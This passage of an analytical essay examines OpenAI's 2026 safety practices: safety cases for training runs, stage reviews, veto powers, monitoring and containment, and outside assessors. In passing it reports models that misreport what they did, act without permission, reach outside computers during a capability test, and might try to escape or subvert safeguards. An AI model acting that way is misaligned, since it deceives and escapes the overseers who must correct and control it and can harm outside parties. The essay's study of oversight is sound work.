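*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes that developers should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop as well as to deploy, and it counts training and fine-tuning as development.

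Suppose OpenAI wants to train a coding agent for a month. It might claim that the agent cannot reach outside computers, and that staff would notice and stop it if it did. The safety case would give evidence for both claims and explain what risk remains. A reviewer could object that the evidence about stopping the agent comes only from tests during office hours, although the training will also run at night.

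Mowshowitz summarizes the guidelines in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. The technical part covers alignment, containment and monitoring. The company should also record dissenting views and imagine in advance how the run could go wrong. It should be able to pause the run or return to an earlier version of the model, and it should investigate misalignment incidents and disclose what it learned.

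Several senior managers, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, would review the safety case, and each could veto the run. Managers responsible for training would be accountable for the safety case in their performance reviews, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*.

The table compares this with the Safeguards Report in version 2.

| Feature | Safeguards Report | Safety case for training |
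|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Deployment of a model with High capability; safeguards also due during development at Critical | A frontier reinforcement learning run |
| Purpose | To show that safeguards sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm | To argue that the run is acceptably safe |
| Decision | The SAG recommends and the leadership decides | Several senior managers review, each with a veto |
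| Standing | Part of version 2 | Guidelines that OpenAI has started to follow; a full safety case is still a goal |

OpenAI's announcement of version 2 described Safeguards Reports as a guide to deployment decisions. A safety case for training starts earlier, whether or not OpenAI has found High capability. OpenAI would still have some discretion over when the requirement applies, because it depends on which runs count as "frontier".

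The vetoes are a bigger change, because a single reviewer could stop a training run under the guidelines, whereas the leadership can overrule the whole SAG under version 2. The value of a veto depends on how free the reviewers are to use it. They are all executives of a company that wants to train the model, and a veto that delays a flagship product would be unpopular. Mowshowitz would also give vetoes to the board and to members of the technical staff. His suggestion fits the July incident, since employees were the ones who had warned about the tests.

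The guidelines might not have prevented that incident. They cover only reinforcement learning and leave out internal and external deployment, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. The July agents were taking a capability test. The guidelines call for a safety analysis before staff use unfinished models to attack the company's own defences, but a separate test of hacking skills might not need a safety case. OpenAI's August monitoring rule handles such tests better because it explicitly includes evaluations.

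Mowshowitz thought the guidelines would put OpenAI "miles ahead" of current practice if it fully implemented them, but he doubted that following all of them would amount to a real safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He wanted OpenAI to count a model's attempt to do something forbidden as an incident even if it failed. This would make the record much more informative, because a model that tries to escape and fails may succeed once it is more capable.

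Sean Heelan, whom Mowshowitz quotes, objected that OpenAI assumes the training must go ahead and then tries to minimize incidents. He argued that it should train only if it can guarantee that its models won't interfere with other people's systems. Mowshowitz was willing to accept some expected damage if it was limited and OpenAI paid for it, but not a risk of unlimited damage. A guarantee is probably impossible for any agent that runs code, but OpenAI could still state how likely an intrusion is and how large it could be, which would let outsiders judge whether the training was worth the risk.

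### A review before each new stage

On 18 November, OpenAI set out three stages for a model, with a safety review before it moves from one to the next. The research stage covers training, testing and other use in sandboxes. Internal deployment is use by staff for practical work, and external deployment is access for anyone outside the company.

At each stage, OpenAI assesses whether the combined protections are enough for the model's capabilities and access. During research it relies more on isolation and monitoring, because it is less certain that the model is aligned. Alignment matters more once the model has wider access.

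Under version 2, most duties depend on whether a model reaches a capability threshold. Under the November scheme, moving a model to a new stage is enough to require a review. OpenAI would therefore have to review an agent before even a small trial by its engineers, which version 2's rule on large-scale internal use probably does not cover. The same would have applied to the long-running model whose internal use OpenAI paused in July.

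A review between stages can also stop a model for reasons other than dangerous capability. OpenAI's decision in September not to release GPT-6.1 Astra is an example, although it came before the November post. In the *Wall Street Journal* interview that Mowshowitz quotes, Saachi Jain, the head of safety, said the model was less honest than GPT-6 Astra about what it had done and sometimes went ahead with a task without asking permission.

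The thresholds are still needed under this scheme. OpenAI may keep training a model after release, and the updated model may be much better at hacking. Customers already have access, so there is no later stage to trigger another review. Version 2 of the framework covers this case because an unexpectedly significant increase in capability can bring an update back into scope. The thresholds also help decide how strong the protections at each stage should be.

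Reviews between stages would not have caught the July incident either, because Internal Model 1 was still in research. To address harm at that stage, OpenAI has to rely on its safety cases and its monitoring and isolation rules. The boundary between research and practical work is also unclear. OpenAI's definition of research includes "using" models in a sandbox, so a large group of agents writing training code there might count as either.

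### Which rules OpenAI has to follow

OpenAI has described its new safety measures as everything from things it already does to things it hopes to do. Some would be easier for the company to abandon than others.

| Standing | Examples | How OpenAI could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Adopted policy | Version 2's rules for High and Critical models | Amend the framework through the SAG and leadership |
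| Stated practice | Monitoring for models at Sol's level or above; reviews between stages; no live internet access in frontier training | Change its internal procedures |
| Aspiration | Safety cases as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power; common standards for the industry | Stop pursuing it |

Even the adopted policy is voluntary, but OpenAI has committed to specific wording, so outsiders can accuse it of violating the policy. Practices that OpenAI has described only outside the policy are harder to enforce. If OpenAI skipped a review between stages, it might contradict its November post without breaking any rule in version 2.

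OpenAI has described safety cases as both a goal and a current practice. In September, it called them "an aspirational north star", explaining that each new level of AI capability brings complexities that make them hard to do as rigorously as in aviation. In November, it wrote that it had "introduced new processes such as safety cases". OpenAI may already prepare safety cases for its training runs while accepting that they fall short of the standard it wants, but outsiders cannot tell how far short without a published example.

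The *Frontier Governance Framework*, which has legal significance in California, may not have covered Internal Model 1, because OpenAI applies it to internal models only in some cases.

OpenAI does not appear to have published a successor to version 2 by early December 2026. In September it said it was working on a framework to codify its training practices, but it is unclear whether this will be the revised Preparedness Framework or a separate document. The April 2025 wording still applies, and it contains neither the safety cases nor the reviews between stages.

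Outside assessors may soon provide better evidence of what OpenAI does. OpenAI described the work of the four organizations it admitted in November as "complementing our safety cases". Mowshowitz reports that Apollo Research will examine four claims: that training did not reward models for subverting safeguards, that strong tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. A safety case needs claims of this kind, and Apollo may reject them, but it has no power to stop a training run.

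OpenAI's proposal for common industry standards would extend some of these duties to other developers. According to the Greek outlet InfoCom, OpenAI wants to base the capability limits in those standards partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next part of a text. A developer can measure perplexity during training without giving the model tools or asking it to hack anything, which would avoid some of the danger of capability tests like the one in July.

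Pachocki acknowledged that laboratories would find it hard to compare their perplexity figures and that perplexity misses improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A model could therefore become much better at hacking without passing the limit. OpenAI also proposed using other evaluations, and wanted the first limit to depend on whether developers can still monitor their models. It did not say who would enforce the limits or what role governments would play.
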